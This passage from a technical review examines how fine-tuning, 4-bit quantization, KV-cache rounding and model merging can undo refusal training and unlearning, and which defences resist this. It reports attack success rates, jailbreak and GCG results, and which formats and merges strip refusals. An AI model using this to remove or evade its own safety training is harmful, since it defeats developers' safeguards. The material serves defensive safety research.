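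Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in a domain where data are easier to find. They pretrained protein sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models and hardly changed performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance for less than 80 dollars, even at 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may be a bigger obstacle for much larger models.

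### Suppressing a domain during pretraining

A model can still learn some of a filtered subject from the text that remains. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), introduced in November, uses part of the discarded text to train against the subject. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, it takes one step of gradient ascent to make the unwanted text less likely. The two kinds of step keep separate optimiser histories. When they shared one, suppression did far more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject it was supposed to keep.

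Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages. They filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, and used the most medical quarter of the removed text for suppression. The attacker then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as a model of the same size trained on the unfiltered data. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

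| Parameters | Filtering | Token-level filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Token-level filtering hides individual medical words instead of whole documents. DETER's advantage over document filtering grows with model size, from 3 to 20 times. The largest DETER model's loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. Its loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

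Gradient ascent did better than six alternatives, including maximising entropy. TAR, which simulated attacks on a finished model, found that maximising entropy worked better than gradient ascent. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ordinary pretraining continually repairs the rest of the model, so suppression need not specify what the model should predict in place of medical text. Starting suppression 60% of the way through training made the 521-million-parameter model somewhat more resistant than starting at the beginning (16 times filtering's figure, compared with 13.5 times), but did more damage to its knowledge of biology.

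The 2.09 million tokens that undid DETER in the largest model are only about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain it, and every model reached the attacker's target. The filtered model's 0.10 million tokens, roughly the length of one book, are far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, which takes little text, whereas answering questions about specific findings requires knowing the facts. On medical questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering to the end of the attack, but token-level filtering caught up with DETER. Glarou and Jaggi caution that they pretrained each model only once and that the trend may not extend to larger models or to truly hazardous subjects.

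### Hiding knowledge and removing it

The case for acting during pretraining rests on the claim that refusal training hides knowledge without removing it. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes later safety training as changing localised, low-dimensional structures without deeply reorganising the model. Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety subspace, which casts doubt on how localised the change is, but the argument requires only that the knowledge survives. If it does, an attacker who fine-tunes the model on ten harmful examples teaches it almost nothing and only gets it to stop refusing. If the knowledge was filtered out of the pretraining data, the attacker has to supply it, and the effort required depends on how much there is to teach.

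Rosati and colleagues offer some support for the claim. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones using a model's activations, and the classifier was no more accurate after harmful fine-tuning. The attack therefore seems to use information the model already had, although a model can recognise a harmful request without knowing how to fulfil it.

In a more convincing test in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that redirects a model's activations on hazardous text. They fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous biology. The circuit-breaking models quickly regained their biology scores, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Since the articles did not teach the hazardous biology, the circuit-breaking models must have retained that knowledge.

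### What filtering cannot remove

The main objection to filtering is that developers can remove only what they can locate in the data. Specific scientific facts suit this approach because they appear in a small share of documents. The protein experiments support this, since removing some families of viruses had little effect on the others in a model with 650 million parameters. But when Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, it closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations.

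Values and habits of behaviour are much harder to filter. O'Brien and colleagues examined another group's models, which were trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that being rude or agreeing to a harmful request doesn't require precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text. Some exposure to harmful text may also help a model recognise what it should refuse. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

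Harmful uses of general skills pose a similar problem. Writing a persuasive fraudulent email takes fluent prose and some knowledge of how offices work, and no filter could remove those without ruining the model. Hossain and colleagues treat ignorance-based safeguards as an alternative to refusal, but developers still have to rely on refusal for this kind of misuse, despite its weaknesses under fine-tuning.

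A model can also use its general reading ability to make up for missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered biology questions well. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But when an attacker fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage, every defence failed, alone or combined.

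## Training for quantization

Quantization can undo alignment even without harmful data or an attacker. Ege Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, which third parties often make with a single command. Quantization is the easiest modification to simulate because its result is predictable.

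### Why rounding can erase a small change

Common 4-bit formats divide each weight matrix into groups, often of 64 weights, and give every group its own scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe the basic version. For a group of weights $w_i$ and $N$ bits,

$$\Delta = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{N-1}}, \qquad Q(w_i) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\Delta}\right).$$

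The scale $\Delta$ is the step between allowed values. Smaller groups usually have smaller steps, but they require more scales, which take up space. In the main format that Kaya tested, 4-bit weights use 4.5 bits each with groups of 64 and 5 bits each with groups of 32.

Suppose the largest weight in a group has a magnitude of 0.8, so the 4-bit step is 0.1. Alignment training moves another weight in the group from 0.50 to 0.53. Rounding returns it to 0.5, the value it would have had without alignment training. Rounding erases the change unless training moves the weight past 0.55, so that it rounds to 0.6. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625 and 0.53 becomes 0.53125, which preserves the change almost exactly.

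Real changes can be much smaller than this. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured what unlearning a set of news articles did to the weights of Llama-2-7B. The average change was about 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. After 4-bit rounding, more than 99.9% had the same value as in the original model. That figure probably overstates the overlap in common formats, because the paper used one step size for a whole matrix or the whole model, and a single large weight can make such a step very coarse.

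Rounding does not always erase small weight changes. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and the weights are spread evenly between them, shifting every weight by 0.03 pushes three in ten across a rounding boundary. Each of those moves by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.03. Rounding has replaced many small, coordinated changes with fewer, larger ones, and only an experiment can establish whether the behaviour survives.

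### Training with the rounding included

Quantization-aware training adds the rounding to the training loop. The developer stores full-precision weights $w$, but the model computes its answers and its loss with $Q(w)$. In the general objective, $Q$ is the simulated modification $m$. The straight-through estimator then supplies the missing derivative:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q(w)}.$$

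To continue the example, let the safety loss be $\max(0,\, 0.53 - w)$, which is zero once the weight reaches 0.53. Ordinary training starts at 0.50 and stops at 0.53. With simulated rounding, the model computes with 0.5 throughout that range, so the loss stays at 0.03. The true derivative is zero because a slightly larger $w$ still rounds to 0.5, so the weight would never change. The straight-through estimator instead uses the slope at the rounded value, which is −1, and raises the stored weight until it passes 0.55. The model then computes with 0.6, and the loss falls to zero. A stored weight of 0.56 also gives zero loss at full precision, so the model is safe both before and after quantization.

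The simulation can be very accurate. When Kaya added the rounding errors of two 4-bit models to the corresponding full-precision weights, the resulting models produced the same first token as the real 4-bit models on at least 99.5% of prompts.

However, quantization-aware training preserves only what its loss measures. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary conversations with LLM-QAT, an existing method of this kind. At 4 bits, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 16.9%. With QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a quantized model, it rose to 42.3%. Most of the increase probably came from the extra training, since the rates were almost the same at 8 bits (15.1% and 41.7%), where rounding is much finer.

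*Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) introduced QDPO, a preference-training method that treats the full-precision model's answers as preferred and trains the quantized model towards them. It aims to improve conversation rather than safety. In 2025, Chen and colleagues listed quantization-aware training designed for safety as future work. The closest tests since then involve unlearning rather than refusals.

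### How much safety quantized models lose

In November 2026, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath published *Jagged Robustness*, an audit of Qwen3-4B in three quantized formats. INT8 and INT4 store weights as 8-bit and 4-bit integers. AWQ is a 4-bit method that uses sample text to decide which weights need the most accurate rounding. Each test had 300 items, and another language model judged the replies.

| Format | Complies with deceptive requests | Complies with unsafe requests | Follows explicit instructions |
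|---|---|---|---|
| Original (16-bit) | 42.7% | 14.7% | 83.3% |
| INT8 | 47.0% | 13.3% | 80.3% |
| AWQ | 45.3% | 11.0% | 77.7% |
| INT4 | 53.7% | 19.0% | 82.3% |

The 11-point rise in deception at INT4 is unlikely to be chance, and the model still followed instructions about as well as before. The changes for unsafe requests are less certain because they differ in direction between formats, and each is small enough to be noise in a sample of 300 items.

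The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seems to have lost far more safety, as its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at INT4. But 42% of its INT4 replies were incoherent, compared with 3% for the original. Asked for an insult, for example, the model kept repeating a sentence about "insinuating". A judge may count such a reply as compliance because it isn't a refusal, even though it is useless. If the judge counted every incoherent reply as compliance, only 35.6% of all replies were both coherent and compliant. If it counted as few as the totals allow, the share was 58%. Based on the compliance score alone, harmful help could therefore have fallen by about a third or risen slightly.

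In June 2026, Kadadekar compared 51 combinations of model and format in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. Kadadekar was looking for "hidden danger", where the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points but a standard measure of text quality fell by no more than 2. GPTQ and AWQ both use sample text to reduce rounding errors. Formats whose names start with Q belong to llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, and the digit gives the approximate number of bits per weight.

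| Format | Models tested | Hidden danger | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Q4_K_M changed refusals barely more than 8-bit rounding did, while two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, sometimes removed most of them. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how much quantization affects refusals. The largest AWQ and GPTQ results need some caution, because the text quality score for Llama-3.2-1B rose by more than 8 points as refusals fell sharply. Rounding should not improve a model's writing, so either the quality measure was unsuitable or something besides the rounding differed between the versions.

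In medicine, too, good performance on ordinary tasks after quantization doesn't guarantee that a model will still refuse unethical requests as often. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions better than the other models, but its refusal rate for unethical medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7% at INT4. Refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models before quantization, a larger difference than any caused by quantization.

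### Why audits disagree

Kaya asked whether 4-bit rounding changes refusals because of how much it disturbs the weights or because of the particular errors it makes. The study compared 4-bit versions of three models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, with the originals on the same prompts, and used 8-bit versions as a control. In one test, the 8-bit versions changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but roughly equally in both directions, so the overall rate stayed about the same. A changed verdict on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of damage.

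Two models changed in opposite directions after quantization. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Llama-3.2-3B did not change in that test, but its compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals, fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 showed no significant change in either test.

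To find the cause, Kaya added artificial errors of the same size as the real ones to full-precision models, using either the real errors in shuffled order or random noise. On average, the resulting models hardly differed from the originals (+0.4 and −1.1 points for the two models that had changed). Reversing the sign of every real error seemed to reverse the effect, and doubling the errors roughly doubled it. The direction of the change therefore depended on the specific rounding errors, not just on their size.

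Competent audits of quantized models can contradict each other. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 22.7 and 20.9 points. In Kaya's tests of the same model, AWQ had no significant effect and GPTQ made it comply slightly less often. The two studies used different prompts and different quantized versions of the model. A developer cannot screen for such changes with a general measure of quality. Halving the rounding errors in Llama-3.2-3B left the probabilities it assigned to ordinary text almost unchanged but reduced its compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points.

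Adding random noise during training, even when it is matched in size to rounding error, is a poor substitute for simulating the rounding, because the noise does not reproduce the errors that the released model will have.

### Unlearned knowledge that returns

Quantization damages unlearning most consistently. Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods that include a loss to preserve usefulness. At full precision, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but after 4-bit quantization they retained 83%.

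The table shows the results for one of the tasks, forgetting the Harry Potter books. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the original text. Both unlearning methods in the table, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), include a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
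|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference. The model that had never trained on the books still lacked knowledge of them at 4 bits. Filtering pretraining data gives the same advantage against fine-tuning. AWQ and GPTQ restored the knowledge about as well as simple rounding did.

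Zhang and colleagues blame the small weight changes that result from low learning rates and the extra loss to protect usefulness. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) add that unlearning ends at a sharp minimum, so rounding easily moves the model out of it. Both may be true, but the scores for a set of BBC news articles support the first explanation. At 4 bits, the unlearned models scored 33.8 and 34.1 for verbatim recall, and the original model scored 34.2. If rounding had only moved the unlearned models out of a sharp minimum, they would have no obvious reason to score so close to the original.

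### Unlearning that survives rounding

Because quantization can erase small weight changes, an obvious remedy is to make larger ones. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the text to forget. When applied to NPO on the Harry Potter books, SURE lowered the 4-bit recall score from 70.9 to 16.1, but it also lowered the score for related knowledge that the model should keep from 50.4 to 34.9. With another unlearning method, SURE reduced accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 35.1% to 0.2%, even before quantization.

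Barros (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freezes the original weights and concentrates the unlearning update in LoRA matrices. On the Harry Potter task, this raised a 4-bit model's score for retained knowledge from 50.2 to 58.1. Mishra and Mehreen instead require that, on the text to be forgotten, the unlearned model's logits differ from the original model's by at least half a quantization step. They report that forgetting then survives 4-bit rounding, but their justification is weak. A step size for weights has no natural meaning for logits, and many tiny weight changes can add up to a large difference in the output without any weight crossing a rounding boundary.

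Wang and colleagues' approach is the closest to quantization-aware training. They estimate how sensitive the forget loss and the retain loss are to each weight, then select the weights with the highest ratio between the two. When computing the forget loss during unlearning, they round the matrix rows that contain these weights as the later quantization would. Selecting about 0.1% of the weights was enough. They also freeze the layers that matter less for forgetting. The table gives 4-bit results for NPO on the news articles, on scales from 0 to 100.

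| Method | Verbatim recall (lower is better) | Knowledge to forget (lower is better) | Knowledge to keep (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 33.2 | 51.4 | 48.2 |
| NPO with SURE | 21.1 | 35.9 | 32.0 |
| NPO with simulated rounding | 21.8 | 34.3 | 37.2 |
| Trained without the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Simulated rounding removes about as much of the targeted knowledge as SURE and preserves more of the other knowledge. The resulting model still has much less of that other knowledge than a model never trained on the articles.

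Some newer unlearning methods remain effective at 4 bits without simulating rounding during training. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by changing a model's internal representations, showed no consistent recovery of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits. With MASC, the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised verbatim recall of the news articles only from 1.1 to 5.8, and recall of the Harry Potter books stayed at 0.9. These results suggest that the failure Zhang and colleagues found is specific to certain unlearning methods, and that developers may be able to avoid it without quantization-aware training.

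### Preserving alignment during quantization

Whoever quantizes a model can also protect its safety while doing so. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim et al., 2025) builds on methods that transform a layer before rounding it. These methods replace $WX$ with $(WT)(T^{-1}X)$, where $T$ is an invertible matrix. At full precision, $T$ and $T^{-1}$ cancel and the output is unchanged. After rounding, different choices of $T$ produce different errors, so the developer can choose among those errors by choosing $T$.

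Standard methods choose $T$ to keep the output as close as possible to the original. Wee and colleagues use a loss with two parts:

$$L = D\big(p_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, p_Q\big) - \alpha\, D\big(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_Q\big).$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term pulls the quantized model's predictions $p_Q$ towards those of the aligned model, and the second pushes them away from those of the base model, which had no alignment training. Each term covers only 500 tokens. The first uses the tokens to which the aligned model gives the highest probability, and the second uses those whose probabilities differ most between the aligned and base models.

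For a harmful request, the aligned model might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.05, while the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.6. If both terms covered the full vocabulary and $\alpha$ were 0.75, the loss would weight each token by $p_{\text{aligned}} - 0.75\,p_{\text{base}}$. Training would make "Sorry" more likely, since its weight is 0.825, and "Sure" less likely, since its weight is −0.4. The negative weight is dangerous because the loss falls without limit as the probability of "Sure" approaches zero. This probably explains why the full-vocabulary version destroyed the model's language ability at $\alpha = 1$, where the restricted version remained stable.

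The tests used models with both weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. The table compares accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, with that of OSTQuant, the strongest standard method.

| Model | Full precision | OSTQuant | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

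Only the result for Llama-3.1-8B is substantial, and it comes from the best of five values of $\alpha$. The other four gave 58.1% to 59.0%, an improvement of 0.6 to 1.5 points over OSTQuant. Recognising the safe option in a multiple-choice question is also different from refusing a harmful request, although Wee and colleagues also report a lower attack success rate for Qwen2-7B. The method takes 26 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and needs no safety data. However, it requires the base model, which not every developer publishes.

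### Repair afterwards

Chen and colleagues' method, Q-resafe, starts from an already quantized model. It gives the same prompts to the original and quantized models and treats the original's answer as the preferred one, much as QDPO does. It then trains the quantized model with the DPO loss and rounds the updates to the quantized model's format. To save computation and protect usefulness, it changes only the weights with the highest values of $|w \cdot \partial L / \partial w|$, a rough estimate of how much the loss depends on each weight.

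For 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, Q-resafe lowered the attack success rate from 16.9% to 1.6% after LLM-QAT and from 42.3% to 2.4% after QLoRA. Ordinary DPO did about as well, with 1.5% and 2.4%, so the choice of weights mainly saves time. Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU-hours, compared with 9.6 and 3.8 for DPO. The repair was less complete at 2 bits, where the attack success rate was 12.4%.

For AWQ, Chen and colleagues used a different version of their method that does no training and leaves the most important weights at 16 bits. This kept attack success rates close to those of the original model, but the result is no longer a true 4-bit model. At their normal setting, which selects 60% of the weights, it would average about 11 bits per weight.

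Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization in *Q-realign* to repair damage from earlier fine-tuning. They train a simple classifier on the aligned model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests. When they quantize the fine-tuned model, they adjust the scaling and clipping so that activations for harmful requests move further to the classifier's harmful side, while those for harmless requests stay close to their previous values. After fine-tuning on data with 10% harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 44.2% of test requests. Q-realign reduced this to 8.7% at 8 bits, with almost no loss of accuracy on the new task. The procedure takes about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

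With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, 13.6% of answers were harmful. When the activations were also cut to 4 bits, the share fell to 2.9%, but Tan and colleagues dismiss this result because accuracy collapsed and the outputs became less coherent. Incoherence made this model look safer and Qwen3-1.7B look more dangerous, so a safety score can be too high or too low when a model's outputs stop making sense.

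The contrastive loss, Q-resafe and Q-realign all require whoever quantizes the model to cooperate. When users quantize the model themselves, the protection must already be in the original weights and work in whichever format they choose.

### From one format to another

Training that protects a change in one quantization format can fail to protect it in another. In the earlier example, training with a step of 0.1 moved the weight from 0.50 to 0.56. A format with larger groups might place that weight in the same group as a weight of 1.04, which makes the step 0.13. Both 0.50 and 0.56 then round to 0.52, and the change disappears again. The weight would have to pass 0.585 for the change to survive in both formats. Adding formats to the simulation therefore tends to require larger changes, which can do more damage to the model's other abilities.

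Wang and colleagues tested transfer most directly. Their main experiments used the 4-bit rounding in bitsandbytes, a widely used software library, and they repeated the test with AWQ and GPTQ. The table shows how much knowledge of the news articles remained after unlearning.

| Format | Gradient ascent | With their method | NPO | With their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bitsandbytes | 50.9 | 33.0 | 51.4 | 34.3 |
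| AWQ | 49.8 | 36.9 | 49.6 | 41.0 |
| GPTQ | 49.3 | 37.9 | 48.9 | 37.8 |

If all three tests used the same unlearned models, between half and three-quarters of the benefit carried over. That is encouraging, but all three formats round the same weights to 4 bits, and the experiment measured forgetting rather than refusals.

Kaya's results suggest that training for quantization would help less with refusals. AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, and Q4_K_M produced neither. If each format affects refusals differently, a model trained to compensate for one format's errors may gain little against another's. Training on several formats might help, as might defences built against fine-tuning, but developers would still have to test each format separately.

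Some quantization formats also round values other than weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines rounding in the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% of harmful requests with a full-precision cache, 65.0% at 4 bits and 34.7% at 2 bits. The weights were the same each time, so training with rounded weights would not have simulated this change.

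The audits cannot establish whether vendors' own low-precision releases are safer. Kaya's study excludes models that their developers prepared with quantization-aware training, and the other audits also quantized finished models. A vendor can at least run its safety tests on the exact low-precision weights that users will download, but those tests no longer apply once somebody converts the model to another format.

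## Training for merging

Unlike quantization, which alters only the developer's own weights, merging also brings in weights from models the developer may never have seen. To train a model to keep refusing after a merge, a developer has to allow for how much of the alignment update the user will keep and what the other models will add.

### How the common methods combine weights

Weight averaging and task arithmetic both follow the general merging formula, $\theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\tau_i$. Averaging $n$ models that share the starting weights $\theta_0$ sets every $\lambda_i$ to $1/n$. Task arithmetic uses one coefficient $\lambda$ that the user chooses, which gives $\theta_0 + \lambda\sum_i \tau_i$. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) reports that the usual recommendation is 0.4 when the user has no validation data for tuning $\lambda$.

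Their own method, TIES, tries to stop task vectors from cancelling each other out. It has three steps.

1. Trim: keep only the largest entries of each task vector, typically 20%, and set the rest to zero. Yadav and colleagues found that this hardly affects a model's performance on its own task.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight $p$, add up the trimmed entries $\hat\tau_i^p$ and take the sign of the total, $\gamma^p = \text{sgn}\left(\sum_i \hat\tau_i^p\right)$.
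3. Merge: average only the entries whose sign is $\gamma^p$. If $A^p$ is the set of models with such entries, then $\tau_m^p = \frac{1}{|A^p|}\sum_{i \in A^p}\hat\tau_i^p$. The merged model is $\theta_0 + \lambda\tau_m$.

Another method, DARE, sets random entries of each task vector to zero and enlarges the others to compensate. Users often combine it with TIES.

The table shows what happens to one weight when a user merges a safety-trained model with two other models, assuming that TIES trims the changes of size 0.1 and keeps the others.

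| Changes (safety model, partner 1, partner 2) | Average | Task arithmetic, $\lambda = 0.4$ | TIES, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6, +0.1, −0.1 | +0.20 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| +0.6, −0.5, −0.4 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.45 |

TIES keeps the safety model's full change to a weight when the other two models barely change it, while averaging the three models keeps a third. But if the other two models' combined change is larger and in the opposite direction, TIES moves the weight further in that direction than averaging does.

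### Dilution and import

A merge can dilute the safety update or import an unsafe update from another model. A formula from Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, separates the two effects. If model $k$ is the aligned one, the merge moves its weights by

$$d = (\lambda_k - 1)\,\tau_k + \sum_{j \neq k}\lambda_j\tau_j.$$

The term with $\tau_k$ measures dilution and is zero when the user keeps the whole alignment update ($\lambda_k = 1$). The sum measures import. Near a minimum of the safety loss, a small displacement $d$ raises that loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}d^{\top}Hd$, where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives at the aligned weights.

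Which effect matters depends on $\theta_0$, the model the merge starts from. Many users add skills to a chat model that is already aligned, so the alignment is part of $\theta_0$ and import is the only danger. If $\theta_0$ is a pretrained model without alignment, both effects apply.

When $\lambda_k = 1$, $d$ depends only on the partners' updates. The developer of the aligned model can then reduce the damage only by flattening the safety loss, as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) aims to do. Moayedikia also proposes a training penalty that keeps updates small in sensitive directions, but the partners' developers would have to apply it. The theory has limited predictive value so far. In a small transformer experiment, the curvature formula ranked merges by damage no better than the plain length of $d$.

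### A refusal margin under dilution

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request whenever its refusal margin, the score for refusing minus the score for complying, is above zero. Let the margin be

$$m(a) = -1 + 3a,$$

where $a$ is the share of the safety update that survives the merge. Without the update the margin is −1, so the model complies. With the full update ($a = 1$) it is 2, and the model refuses. At $a = 0.3$ it is −0.1, and the model complies again. An average of three models leaves $a = 1/3$, exactly on the boundary.

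For the model to refuse at $a = 0.3$, the slope $s$ must satisfy $-1 + 0.3s > 0$, so it must exceed 3.33. The margin at full strength would then be above 2.33, only slightly more than before. Refusing at $a = 0.1$ would require a much steeper slope, above 10, and a full-strength margin above 9.

Simulating the merge during training pushes the slope up. With the common loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, the gradient with respect to the slope has size $a\,\sigma(-m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At the original slope of 3, that is 0.12 for the released model and 0.16 for the simulated merge at $a = 0.3$. The simulated merge has the larger gradient, despite the smaller factor $a$, because the released model already refuses by a comfortable margin.

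The example assumes that the margin is linear in $a$, which is a reasonable approximation for small weight changes, but a real network's margin could drop suddenly or level off. The example also leaves out import. If the partners lower the margin by $b$, the margin is $-1 + sa - b$, and a given slope $s$ protects the model only up to some value of $b$.

### Safety measurements after merging

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) directly measured the dilution of safety training by merging Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the base model's share rose, then levelled off near the base model's own score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. But a chat model that refuses less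 often after merging still follows instructions well, so its harmful answers may be more useful than the base model's.

When safety is one task vector among several, how much of it survives depends heavily on the merging method. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) merged a model trained to refuse with models trained for other tasks. The merged 4-billion-parameter model refused at most 25% of HarmBench prompts after averaging, compared with 50% after task arithmetic and 68.5% after TIES. The paper suggests that refusal training makes a localised change, which TIES preserves by discarding small entries. Another reason may be that TIES does not divide a change by the number of models when only the safety model made it.

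Task arithmetic and TIES reached those figures with models trained three times as long as the baseline. Longer training probably enlarges the safety update, much like a steeper slope in the margin example, but it didn't help averaging. Another method, greedy selection, achieved a refusal rate of at most 23%. Song and Zheng explain that this method adds a model to the average only if the validation score improves. If that score measures only accuracy, the method can leave out the safety model.

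The older concern is that merging can import unsafe behavior into an aligned model. In 2024, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* that merging an aligned model with models trained for particular skills could make it less safe. They classified answers to a fixed set of harmful prompts, so they did not measure how a model responds to an attacker who adapts.

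*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) tested both fixed prompts and adaptive attacks. The researchers made 120 merged models by adding either a maths update or an uncensored model's update to one of three aligned chat models, using four merging methods and five coefficients. The adaptive attack, GCG, searches for text that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. An attack counted as successful only if two classifiers both judged the answer harmful. The table gives attack success rates on 50 harmful requests for task arithmetic with $\lambda = 0.6$.

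| Aligned model | Prompts | No merge | With maths | With uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 24% | 10% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 48% | 28% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG | 22% | 12% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 50% | 64% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 50% | 54% | 68% |

The update from the uncensored model had the clearest effect. On the full set of 400 fixed prompts, it raised the attack success rate from 20% to as much as 61% for Qwen and from 17% to 54% for Llama. The maths update appeared to make both models safer, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to how the classifiers scored copyright requests. Harmless data can also make a model less safe. A general instruction update raised Qwen's rate on fixed prompts from 20% to 28%.

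The four merging methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other. This is consistent with the large differences in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, because here the alignment was already in the starting weights and each merge added only one task vector, so TIES had no conflicts to resolve.

Ma and colleagues emphasise that testing with fixed prompts can make a vulnerable merged model look safe. A Gemma-2-9B model merged with the maths update answered 2% of harmful requests when the prompts were fixed, but 60% when an attacker could try six public jailbreak templates. The original Gemma model answered 64% with the same templates, so the merge did not cause this weakness. The finding is still a good reason to test merged models with adaptive attacks.

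### MergePrint

The clearest example of training for a later merge protects ownership rather than safety. In *MERGEPRINT*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) train a model to produce a chosen word in response to a secret input, which serves as a fingerprint. If somebody merges the model into another and offers the result through an online service, the owner can enter the secret input and check for the word.

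The owner does not know which models a user will choose, so MergePrint simulates the merge with the base model $\theta_b$ as the only partner. For an owner's model $\theta_o$, the simulated merge is

$$\tilde\theta(\alpha) = \theta_b + \alpha(\theta_o - \theta_b).$$

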